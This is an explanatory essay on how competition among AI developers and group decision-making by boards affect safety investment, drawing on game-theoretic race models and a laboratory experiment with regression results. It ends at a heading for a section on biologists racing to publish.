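# Group Decisions, Rivalry and Safety Investment among AI Developers

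## Having rivals and deciding as a group are separate influences

Private companies build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They compete for customers, researchers and computing hardware, and their boards, executives and committees make the major decisions. Either competition or group decision-making could lower what a company spends on making its systems safe. Economists and AI researchers have studied the competition, mostly with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Psychologists and experimental economists have studied group decisions in the laboratory, mostly without AI in mind.

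In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for slowing the development of AI capabilities to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) opens with his proposal, then models two firms that each choose how fast to develop.

One person in charge of a powerful AI project would differ in two ways from several competing companies with boards and executives. The person would have no rivals, and would decide alone rather than in a group. Either difference could affect how careful they are, so a two-by-two table is used to separate them.

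| | No rivals | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | A director with sole authority over the only project of its kind | A founder with full control of a company that races other companies |
| A group decides | A committee of governments that runs the only project of its kind | A company whose board sets strategy while other companies race it |

The effect of rivalry is the change in safety investment across a row, when a developer faces competitors instead of none. The effect of group decision is the change in a competitor's choice down the right-hand column, when a group makes it instead of one person in the same game. Groups and individuals may also differ in the left-hand column, where nobody is competing, because they may take different risks.

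The newcomer's question compares the top left corner with the bottom right, which does not separate the effect of rivalry from that of group decision. In an invented example, the lone director spends 30 per cent of the budget on safety and the company with a board and rivals spends 10 per cent. If the founder who faces rivals spends 12 per cent, rivalry accounts for 18 points of the gap and group decision for 2. If the founder spends 28 per cent, those shares are reversed. The remedy depends on the cause. If rivalry causes the shortfall, handing a company to a single careful person would do little. Merging all the companies into one would remove the rivalry, but it would do little if the shortfall comes from the way boards decide.

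### What safety investment costs

Safety investment means the money, staff and computing power that a developer devotes to making its systems less likely to cause harm, and the delays it accepts for that purpose. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written by three researchers then at OpenAI, gave an early account of what this involves: testing during development, studying a system's likely social effects before release, and being willing to abandon projects that fail a high standard of safety or delay a release until the evidence is available.

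Most of these safety measures delay development or release. Engineers and computers that test one model are not training the next, and a finished model earns nothing while it waits for an evaluation. The argument holds even if safety work contributes to progress, as long as the same money and staff would have produced a system sooner if the developer had put them elsewhere. Other measures have drawbacks that have little to do with time. Askell and colleagues mention limiting the speed of self-driving cars, which makes the product worse, and refusing to build a certain kind of facial recognition system, which gives up revenue.

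A delay hurts a company more when being first brings a larger benefit. An early company may hold patents or secrets, make it costly for customers to switch, and claim scarce hardware, data and talent before others arrive. A later company can learn from the leader's research and enter with a clearer view of the market and regulation. The 2019 paper acknowledges that these later advantages may outweigh the leader's, but it analyzes pessimistic cases in which being first brings at least a moderate benefit. It reasons from economic theory and does not measure what safety work costs any actual company.

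A developer that has rivals loses market share by moving slowly. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a team that takes precautions and moves at speed 1, competing with a team that skips them and moves faster. The two divide a fixed benefit in proportion to speed, so if the faster team moves at speed 1.5, it takes 60 per cent. A team with no rival would keep the whole benefit at either speed.

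A developer without rivals is not necessarily more careful, however. Askell and colleagues expect that a company certain of being first would invest in safety only as far as regulators, liability law and customers give it an incentive to. If that company could also shut out later competitors, its customers would have less power to demand a safer product. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) likewise warns against assuming that competition always reduces safety, because liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can change the result. Whether rivalry increases or reduces safety therefore needs to be established case by case.

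### Two developers, two choices

The prisoner's dilemma is the usual way to show how rivalry could lower safety investment. In this game, each side gains by competing whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both compete than if neither does. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess and incriminate each other.

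Suppose developers A and B each choose between "careful", with a full programme of safety work, and "fast", with much less. Each cell of the matrix lists A's payoff first.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| A is fast | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

The numbers are invented. They represent what the developers themselves care about, such as revenue, reputation and their own losses from any accident. They exclude harm to outsiders, so even the outcome where both developers are careful may be less safe than the public would want.

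If B is careful, A gets 6 by being careful and 8 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 3 by being fast. A therefore does better by being fast whatever B does, and does not need to predict B's choice or know B's payoffs. B can reason in the same way, so both go fast and get 3, although both could have had 6 by being careful. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains, the argument depends only on the order of the payoffs (here 8, 6, 3, 0), not on their size.

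The matrix shows two separate incentives for A to go fast. Greed is the motive to gain from the other side's cooperation. When B is careful, going fast raises A's payoff by 2, from 6 to 8. Fear is the motive to avoid being exploited. When B is fast, going fast raises A's payoff by 3, from 0 to 3. Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016), in *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, use "greed" and "fear" only for these payoff differences, not for feelings. Psychologists more often use the words for the motives themselves, which they measure by asking people why they chose as they did.

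The two combine in a simple formula. Let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will be careful. A's expected advantage from going fast is then greed times p plus fear times (1 − p):

2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p

A's advantage from racing is 3 if A is certain that B will race and 2 if A is certain that B will not, so trusting B would not be enough to make A careful in this game.

A change in the payoffs can remove greed. Suppose customers abandon the riskier product whenever a safer one is on sale, so that a developer that goes fast alone gets 5 instead of 8. A now does better by matching B's care (6 against 5), but fear remains at 3. If p is the chance A gives to B being careful, A should be careful when 6p is greater than 5p + 3(1 − p), which means when p is above 75 per cent. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and its outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

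This second game also shows how deciding as a group could matter on its own. If a founder thinks B is 80 per cent likely to be careful and a board thinks 60 per cent, the founder chooses careful and the board chooses fast, even though the payoffs and the rival are the same. Whether boards really are more suspicious than founders depends on how people behave, so it can't be worked out from a payoff matrix.

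Researchers disagree about how well the original matrix describes AI development. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing towards artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth of ability) as a prisoner's dilemma, then rejects it. It objects partly that racing makes the opponent more likely to race, so A cannot treat B's choice as fixed, and going fast may not be in A's interest. Askell and colleagues note that companies can take varying degrees of care, may neglect safety without deciding to, and may misread each other's actions. They add that real companies meet repeatedly, which gives them a chance to build trust and a reason to fear retaliation, so a single round of the game probably makes the prospects look worse than they are.

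### Board, chief executive and coalition

"A group decides" can mean several things, and experiments on one kind of group need not hold for another.

A unitary group discusses and then makes one binding choice. Kugler, Kausel and Kocher (2012), in *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals*, also require that the members have no conflicting interests in the payoffs. A company board is the nearest match, and their review cites boards deciding corporate strategy as an example of a group making choices in a game. The match is imperfect because directors may represent different investors, and some may gain more than others from an early release.

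A representative is one person who chooses on behalf of a group that shares the result. A chief executive who sets a release date or negotiates with a rival company is in roughly this position. Even when choosing alone, a chief executive does not automatically belong in the top row of the first table, because investors, directors and staff share the consequences and may demand an explanation. A founder with full control and no one to satisfy is closer to the lone individual.

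In some groups, nobody decides for the whole group, and each member chooses how much to contribute. Bornstein (2002), in *Intergroup Conflict*, calls contests between such groups team games, because members' interests conflict within each group as well as between groups. A coalition of companies resembles such a group. Suppose five companies pool safety research, and each unit a company contributes costs it 1 and gives all five companies a benefit of 0.4 each. The coalition gains 2 from the unit, but the contributor gets back only 0.4, so each company would rather leave the work to the other four. If the five could bind themselves to a joint plan, they would act much more like a unitary group.

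A single company can have a board that votes on strategy, a chief executive who deals with competitors, and research teams that decide how much effort to put into work that benefits everyone.

### What each body of research compares

Race models compare situations with different competitive pressures but usually leave out how each company makes decisions internally. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* treats each firm as a single player that maximises profit. Such a model can show how a rival, a prize or a common danger changes a firm's best choice, but not how deciding as a group changes it, because the model contains no groups. One recent experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), also provides evidence about rivalry, relating participants' choices to their opponent's last move and to their own position in the race.

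Research on groups holds the game constant and changes whether individuals or groups play it. In experiments, groups facing groups generally compete more than individuals facing individuals, as Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues found in *Beyond the Group Mind*, a review of 130 comparisons. Psychologists call this the discontinuity effect. Kugler and colleagues explain that under traditional game theory, if every player is rational and self-interested and the game has one solution, individuals and groups should both choose that solution.

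*Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (Wildschut, van Horen and Hart, 2015) reports an experiment that compared people playing for themselves with people playing as members of a group. The researchers seated 236 students in separate cubicles and had each play one round of a prisoner's dilemma against the person opposite, after a minute's conversation by video. They told some students that they would keep their own earnings, and others that they belonged to a group of three that would divide its earnings equally. The payoff matrix was the same for everyone, but the students in groups competed more on average, chiefly when they expected to discuss their choice with their own group afterwards.

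Two features of the experiment limit how far this result applies to AI companies. The group members never deliberated or voted, so they were closer to representatives than to a board. Every student also had an opponent, so the experiment did not measure the effect of having a rival.

In most of this research, experimenters replace two individuals with two groups, which changes the opponent as well as the decision-maker. Kugler and colleagues describe one explanation of the discontinuity effect, which is that groups compete because they expect other groups to be greedy. If that is right, some of the extra competition comes from facing a group, and a board would compete less against a lone founder than against another board.

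Findings about rivalry therefore do not establish anything about boards, and findings about groups do not show that competition lowers safety investment. Kitts and colleagues do not assume that individual responses to greed and fear carry over to companies whose strategies come from boards and management teams. No published experiment appears to have run the same AI race once with individuals and once with groups. Such an experiment would also need individuals and groups playing without a rival, because otherwise its results would fill only the right-hand column of the table.

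## How rivalry lowers safety investment in race models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers can lose market share by being cautious. Race models formalise this concern by having each developer weigh how much cutting safety improves its chance of winning against how much it raises the chance of disaster. The modeller then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own choice.

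In these models, having a rival usually makes a developer less careful. Modellers disagree about whether additional rivals make developers even less careful, and about whether the prospect of a bigger disaster would slow developers down. Most of the disagreement comes from a few assumptions about who causes a disaster and who suffers from it.

### Teams that trade caution for a lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, with every value between 0 and a maximum, µ, equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its project has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding and a 30 per cent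 chance of ending in disaster. The losers' safety levels do not affect the outcome.

The maximum µ determines how much skill matters. The smaller it is, the closer together the teams' capabilities usually are, and the more likely a small cut in safety is to change who wins.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own project succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". The team does not mind who succeeds when e is 0, and a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster when e is 1.

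Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. All n teams then face the same problem and choose the same safety level, s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, since the AI works with probability s and the team prefers its own success to a rival's by e. The gain is therefore εse/µ. On the other side, the team is more likely by ε to cause a disaster if it wins, and it wins with probability 1/n, so the cost is ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

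s = µ / (en)

or at complete safety, if this formula gives more than 1.

Extra teams raise the risk of disaster by weakening each team's incentive to be safe. Skimping on safety raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, however many rivals it has. The expected harm from doing so shrinks as the number of rivals grows, because a team in a crowded race will probably lose, and its carelessness does harm only if it wins. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the probability of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. Halving the enmity, e, eliminates the risk with two teams and lowers it to 60 per cent with five.

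Information about capabilities also raises the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams cut safety most, because they need to in order to win. If every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins, but its lead limits how much safety it can choose. At e = 1, a lead of 0.3 over the second team means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following probabilities of disaster when µ = 2 and e = 1.

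| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Two uninformed teams already choose complete safety here, so information can only make them less careful. Having no information is the safest condition throughout the model, although the safety ranking of the other two conditions can reverse when enmity and µ are both low.

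Adding teams raises the risk, with one exception that can occur when each team knows only its own capability. The danger then comes from winners with low capability, who are less likely when there are many teams. With e = 0.5, going from two teams to five still raises the risk from 56 to 72 per cent at µ = 1, but lowers it from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent at µ = 6, where skill matters much more.

### One budget for speed and safety

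Real developers can buy capability, which teams in the 2013 model cannot, and the money comes out of the same budget as safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) center their model on this choice in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises their chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

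In the model, when the same industry resources are spread over more firms, which is called fragmentation, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so total speed rises. AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives.

The model also has a critical market size, below which a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI. In larger markets, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that does so, yet firms still race. Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. The researchers think this helps explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while spending billions on development. A rule that binds everyone would relieve the pressure on each of them to keep racing.

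Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety reverses when the number of firms passes the critical size. When there are few firms, more money or computing power can make AGI safer, because developers can spend on safety as well as speed. In a crowded market, the same increase makes AGI more dangerous. A likely reason is that firms invest in safety to protect a prize worth winning, and lose that motive once even the winner expects to do badly. A cap on computing power could therefore reduce safety in a concentrated industry and improve it in a fragmented one. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

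### A worked example with n developers

The effect of rivalry is easier to see in an invented example simple enough to solve by hand. Each of n developers puts a share x of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of winning is proportional to its x, and if it wins, it causes a disaster with probability x. A developer gets 1 if it wins safely, −L if a rival wins safely, and −D if anyone causes a disaster.

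Suppose all the developers have chosen the same x and one of them considers adding a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε(n−1)/(n²x). Winning instead of losing matters only if there is no disaster, which has probability 1 − x, and is then worth 1 + L. So the gain is

ε(n−1)(1+L)(1−x) / (n²x)

The cost arises only if the developer wins, which has probability 1/n. A disaster is then more likely by ε, and it turns a payoff of 1 into −D. So the cost is

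ε(1+D) / n

Setting the two equal and solving for x gives the symmetric equilibrium:

x = (n−1)(1+L) / [(n−1)(1+L) + n(1+D)]

With D = 1, the developers choose these shares for speed:

| | L = 0 | L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 0 | 0 |
| Two developers | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Five developers | 0.29 | 0.44 |

A lone developer is certain to win, so speed only adds risk and it chooses x = 0. Since the winner's x is also the probability of disaster, adding one rival raises that probability from 0 to 20 per cent when L = 0. Adding more rivals could never raise it above a third. The two developers would prefer a slower race, since each expects a payoff of 0.2 in equilibrium but would expect almost 0.5 if both kept x close to zero.

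There is a critical market size here too if a disaster is bad enough. With L = 1 and D = 4, the winner of a race between two developers expects a payoff of about 0.17, but with a third developer the winner expects to lose about 0.05. None of the three wants to drop out, because it would still suffer if a rival won or caused a disaster.

The effect of rivalry enters the model through n, while a more competitive decision-maker acts as if L were larger. Suppose that two founders do not mind losing to each other (L = 0). If both are replaced by boards that consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster (L = 1), the share devoted to speed rises from 0.20 to 0.33, a bigger increase than three more rivals would cause. If only one company makes this change, its board chooses 0.30, and the founder at the other company also becomes less careful, raising the share from 0.20 to about 0.235.

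Expectations could have a similar effect. A board with L = 0 that expected its rival to choose 0.30 would choose 0.23, while a founder who correctly expected 0.20 would choose 0.20. In this example, a difference in L of this size would matter as much as a substantial change in the number of competitors. Nobody has measured L for real developers, so the example cannot show whether boards or rivals matter more.

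### When a bigger disaster deters nobody

In the worked example, developers become more careful as disasters become worse. When D rises from 1 to 9, two developers with L = 0 cut the share they put into speed from 0.20 to about 0.05. By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) finds that the size of the disaster has no effect on when competitors deploy AGI.

Tan's race has two players and ends when one of them deploys. Deployment costs I, and the AGI is worth V and safe with probability q. In the simplest case the winner takes everything. The player that deploys expects

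qV − (1−q)D − I

The player that holds back gets nothing if the AGI is safe, and suffers the disaster along with everyone else if it is not:

−(1−q)D

The disaster term is the same in both expressions, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying is better than having a rival deploy first whenever qV is greater than I. If q is 0.5 and I is 1, a player deploys whenever V is greater than 2, whether D is 10 or 100.

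Deploying is a good investment only if its expected payoff is above zero, and that does depend on D. In the same example, V has to exceed 12 when D is 10, and 102 when D is 100. When V is between 2 and the threshold for a given D, players deploy an AGI that they expect to leave them worse off. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it widens as the disaster gets worse.

The same cancellation occurs in the worked example. The benefit of winning instead of losing was (1+L)(1−x), which does not contain D because a disaster is equally likely whoever wins. D remains only in the downside of cutting safety, because a developer can choose how safe its own system will be. Tan's players cannot make that choice at the moment of deployment, since the time already spent on research fixes q and they decide only who goes first.

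Both results could therefore hold for the same company at different times. The prospect of a worse disaster gives the company a reason to spend more on safety while it is still developing a system, but not to hold back a finished system if a rival is about to release one that is just as dangerous. Tan acknowledges that developers could respond to a higher D with more safety research, which would raise q.

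The results of race models also depend heavily on the assumption that the rival will go ahead regardless. In a prisoner's dilemma model from RAND, as Tan describes it, the players choose before the race has started, and mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Nuclear deterrence works similarly. A state that refrains from a first strike can expect to avoid the war, so the more destructive the war would be, the stronger its reason to refrain.

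The size of the disaster, D, matters again in Tan's calculation if a player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, but a larger D then makes the player deploy sooner. Suppose D is 10 and the player believes that its own AGI is 60 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's 50 per cent. Deploying first appears to cut the expected harm from 5 to 4. That reduction covers the whole cost of deployment, so the player would deploy an AGI of any positive value. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". Both rivals can have it, although they cannot both be right about whose system is safer.

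### Second prizes and safer products

A race is less dangerous when second place is worth more relative to first. If second place were worth half as much as first in the worked example, L would be −0.5, and two developers would put 0.11 of their resources into speed instead of 0.20. If both places were worth the same, they would put nothing into speed. In Tan's example, letting the second player keep 40 per cent of the market raises the value at which someone deploys from 2 to 10. The advantages of arriving later that Askell and colleagues described, such as learning from the leader's research, would also make a race less dangerous.

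Customers who prefer a reliable product weaken the link between speed and success. Suppose the chance of winning in the worked example were proportional to the square root of x, so that doubling speed no longer doubled a developer's odds against its rival. With D = 1 and L = 0, two developers would again choose x = 0.11. If speed did not affect who won, developers would choose x = 0 regardless of the number of rivals.

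Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, give two further reasons why an early release may bring lasting advantages in AI. User data improves a model, which attracts more users, and a good internal model speeds up work on the next one. They add that these effects may be stronger in some applications than in others. A specialised medical product and a general chatbot could therefore have quite different values of L.

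These calculations all leave out repeated encounters between developers. Experimenters have studied a repeated race between safe and unsafe development. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms with equal capabilities can both pause as long as they are not too far ahead of safety research.

### The second rival and the fifth

In the worked example, the first rival adds most of the danger and later ones add a little. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that later rivals can instead reduce the danger. Two competitors are the worst case, more dangerous than a lone developer, and recklessness declines as more join. Polborn is also an author of the 2026 model in which fragmentation makes AGI riskier, so the disagreement comes from the models' different assumptions.

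In his 2025 model, every developer deploys its system, and a catastrophe happens if the least restrained system crosses a danger threshold that nobody knows in advance. Loosening the restrictions on a system makes it more powerful and more likely to win a contest. With n equal competitors, the gain in the chance of winning is proportional to (n−1)/n², which is 0.25 for two developers and 0.16 for five. The gain is smaller in a larger field because a slightly stronger product is less likely to decide who wins.

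The same fraction appears in the worked example, but there more rivals make each developer less careful. This is because in the example, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a developer's carelessness does harm only if that developer wins, so its expected loss from being reckless falls in proportion to the number of rivals. In Polborn's model, a developer can cause a catastrophe without winning. If developers value winning much less than survival, their expected loss hardly falls as rivals join, while their incentive to loosen restrictions weakens, so they become more careful.

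The effect of a fifth rival depends partly on whether a losing developer's system is still dangerous. If the first very powerful system determines the outcome, extra competitors probably increase the risk. But if every company releases a system that could do serious harm, Polborn's account of the incentives seems more accurate. An important limitation of his model is that all the systems share one threshold, so five equally restrained systems are no more dangerous than two. If each could fail in its own way, more developers would mean more chances of failure, even if each were a little more careful.

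Polborn also found that in equilibrium, all players choose the same level of restriction, and only the player who most wants to win determines which levels are possible. A more cautious player gains nothing by being stricter than the rest, because the danger depends on the riskiest system and extra restrictions only lower the cautious player's chance of winning. One unusually competitive board could therefore lower safety across the industry.

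Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the effect of additional developers. Each lab in his model devotes 5 per cent of its computing power to safety and chooses how much to devote to capability research. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
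|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These figures depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. He took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that three labs would choose 50 per cent. He also assumed that adding a lab does not by itself increase the danger if all the labs keep the same research share. When he assumed instead that each new lab adds its own danger, labs could respond by racing less hard, but the total risk still rose with each added lab, up to the five he tested.

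Gan separates two reasons why labs go faster than a common rule would allow. A lab bears only part of the danger that its speed creates, and it hopes to take the prize from the others. If arriving early had no effect on who won the prize, the probability of catastrophe with three labs would fall from 75 to 12 per cent. If each lab had to take into account all the danger it created but still competed for the prize, the probability would fall to 33 per cent. The two motives reinforce each other, so their separate effects should not be added.

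Requiring more safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe less in this model than one might expect. When Gan raised the share of computing power each lab devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs put all the rest into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe fell only to 54 per cent. Judging safety by investment alone can therefore overstate the gain if developers remain free to speed up.

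### A lone developer can be careless too

The lone developer in the worked example chooses complete safety because it has no deadline, understands the risk and suffers the full loss from a disaster. If any of these conditions is missing, the comparison with competing developers is less clear.

Impatience alone can greatly raise the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's model, the common rule for all the labs leaves a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe if it can take 69 months, but at least a 47 per cent chance if it can delay the labs by no more than 12 months. A single director who faced a political deadline, or wanted the benefits of AI within a few years, might be in much the same position.

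A lone company may also cause harm that falls mostly on others. Choi and colleagues begin with a monopolist that can either release a system now or test it first and release it later. Releasing now reveals for certain whether the system is safe, and the company can withdraw an unsafe system. Testing finds only some of the faults.

Suppose a monopolist's system has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe. A safe system earns the company 1 in each of two periods, an unsafe one costs it 5 in liability, and testing would catch half of all faults. If the company releases the system now, it expects to earn 1.6 and pay 1.0, for a profit of 0.6. If it tests first, it gives up a period's earnings and still has a 10 per cent chance of missing a fault, so it expects a profit of 0.8 minus 0.5, or 0.3. The company therefore releases the system untested, even though it has no rival. If an unsafe system did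 harm worth 20 to society, and a safe one gave consumers a benefit of 1 in each period, society would be better off if the company never released the system at all.

In this model, a monopolist is too ready to release when the ratio of total harm to its own liability exceeds the ratio of total benefit to its own profit. In the example, those ratios are 4 and 2. Higher liability could correct this without changing the number of companies.

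When Choi and colleagues add a second company to their model, competition can make release earlier or later. In a race to the bottom, both companies release early even though they would earn more in total by waiting. This becomes more likely as the advantage of going first grows and as the two systems become more alike. If one system is safe, a similar one probably is too, so a company that waits will probably face a safe competitor that already has most of the market. Fear of missing out can sometimes be enough to cause the race, with each company releasing early only because it expects the other to.

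At higher levels of risk, the incentive can reverse. If the systems are similar and internal tests are not very informative, each company would like the other to go first and reveal whether the technology works. One or both then wait when a merged company would have released both systems at once. Competition makes them more cautious here, though Choi and colleagues count the delay as a loss when early use would have produced valuable information. If the harm to society would be large enough, it can be best if neither releases early. The result depends on a company being able to withdraw an unsafe system before it does further damage, so it offers little reassurance about irreversible disasters.

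## Evidence from experiments and real research races

Race models assume that developers know their own interests and calculate well. Few researchers have tested how people behave in such a race. The most direct test uses a game that Han, Pereira and colleagues devised as a mathematical model in *To regulate or not* (2019).

### The Safe or Unsafe game

In each round, two developers choose between safe work, which has a cost, and unsafe work, which is free and s times as fast. Their speeds determine how they split the round's income, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. A developer that always chooses unsafe work loses all its gains with probability p.

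The model uses evolutionary game theory. Developers in a population tend to copy those with higher payoffs rather than work out an equilibrium, so behaviour that earns higher payoffs spreads.

Suppose the prize is so large that the income from each round hardly matters. Two safe developers share the prize, so each expects 1/2. Two unsafe developers finish s times as quickly, so over the same period each expects (1 − p)s/2. An unsafe developer facing a safe one expects (1 − p)s, and the safe one gets nothing. Both are better off being safe if 1/2 is greater than (1 − p)s/2, which means

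p > 1 − 1/s

But safe behaviour spreads only if it earns more against a population that is half safe and half unsafe. That requires 1/2 to be greater than (1 − p)s + (1 − p)s/2, or

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. When the risk is between them, unsafe development takes over even though the developers would all do better by being safe.

If the prize is distant, each round's income matters more and the problem can reverse. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* explains that developers may then take more precautions than their collective interest requires, because the risk is low. The paper also simulates developers who compete only with their neighbours in a network. A regular grid changed little, but unsafe development became less common in networks where a few developers had many connections and most had few.

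### How people played it

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an online experiment in which people played a version of this game. Each participant ran a company that raced against one other participant's. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5.

If both companies chose Safe, each earned 1 unit for the round. If both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe company earned 2.4 and the Safe company 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, for an expected length of nine rounds. The company ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies shared it.

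A winner that had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in a third of its rounds had a 20 per cent chance of losing everything. A company that lost the race faced no such risk and kept its earnings from the rounds.

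The table shows what a company could expect to earn in total if neither side ever changed its choice.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With a maximum risk of 60 or 90 per cent, two companies that always chose Safe would do far better than two that always chose Unsafe. But each still had a reason to cheat a little, because a company that chose Unsafe just once against an opponent that always chose Safe would win by half a step. In a nine-round race, that one choice would carry only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, even with the 90 per cent maximum.

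The researchers registered two main hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but after the first round participants chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time in both treatments. They also expected attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often people chose Unsafe, but they found no such relationship.

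The researchers added the treatment with a 10 per cent maximum after seeing how the first participants behaved. Participants in this treatment chose Unsafe more often, 64 per cent of the time. However, the researchers ran the treatments months apart and with different mixes of participants. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the sample in the treatment with a 10 per cent maximum and 23 per cent in the one with a 60 per cent maximum. In regressions that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the frequency of Unsafe choices did not differ significantly between the treatments.

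The data did not support the researchers' hypotheses, so they looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices that 338 participants made after the first round. The estimates below come from their most detailed regression.

| What preceded the choice | Coefficient | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent chose Unsafe in the previous round | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | Up 83% |
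| The participant was one step further ahead | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | Down 26% |
| The participant chose Unsafe in the first round | 0.217 (p < 0.1) | Up 24% |

Of the possible influences on a player's choice, the opponent's last move has the best support. People who had just seen their opponent choose Unsafe were more likely to choose it themselves, and this pattern appeared in every version of the regression. It was weaker in the preregistered type of model, which allowed each pair of players to have its own general tendency to choose Unsafe (coefficient 0.282, p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from lasting differences between pairs.

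The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The estimate of −0.296 applies when both players have just chosen Safe. When the participant has just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the coefficients add up to about +0.17, so a bigger lead went with slightly more Unsafe play. A simpler regression that averaged over these situations gave 0.065, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Unsafe choices also create leads, which makes it hard to tell whether a player's position influences their choices or only reflects them.

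All three results are exploratory, and the researchers describe them as associations, not causal effects. The regressions also leave most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

### A rival in every race

Every participant had a rival, which is the most important limitation on what the results show about rivalry. The researchers varied the maximum risk but not the competition, so they could not measure how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. Some people may have chosen Unsafe because they enjoyed the gamble or misunderstood the odds, and might have done the same without an opponent.

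A treatment with a single company would have helped to estimate the effect of rivalry. If the same payoff rule applied, a lone company would earn 3 units for a Safe round and 4 for an Unsafe one, and would be certain of the prize. In a nine-round race, it could expect 127 units from always choosing Safe. Always choosing Unsafe would give it about 122 units with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, and much less in the other treatments. It would therefore have little reason to choose Unsafe, and researchers could compare its choices with those of competing companies.

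In the experiment, a setback also cost only the winner its earnings, so losing the race was a way to avoid the danger. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Tan, a disaster harms the losers too. Shared harm might make people more careful because their choices could hurt others, or less careful because an opponent's recklessness could ruin them anyway.

The researchers add that their race was short and simple compared with real technological competition, which involves many companies, regulators, reputations and uncertainty about what each side can do.

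### Biologists racing to publish

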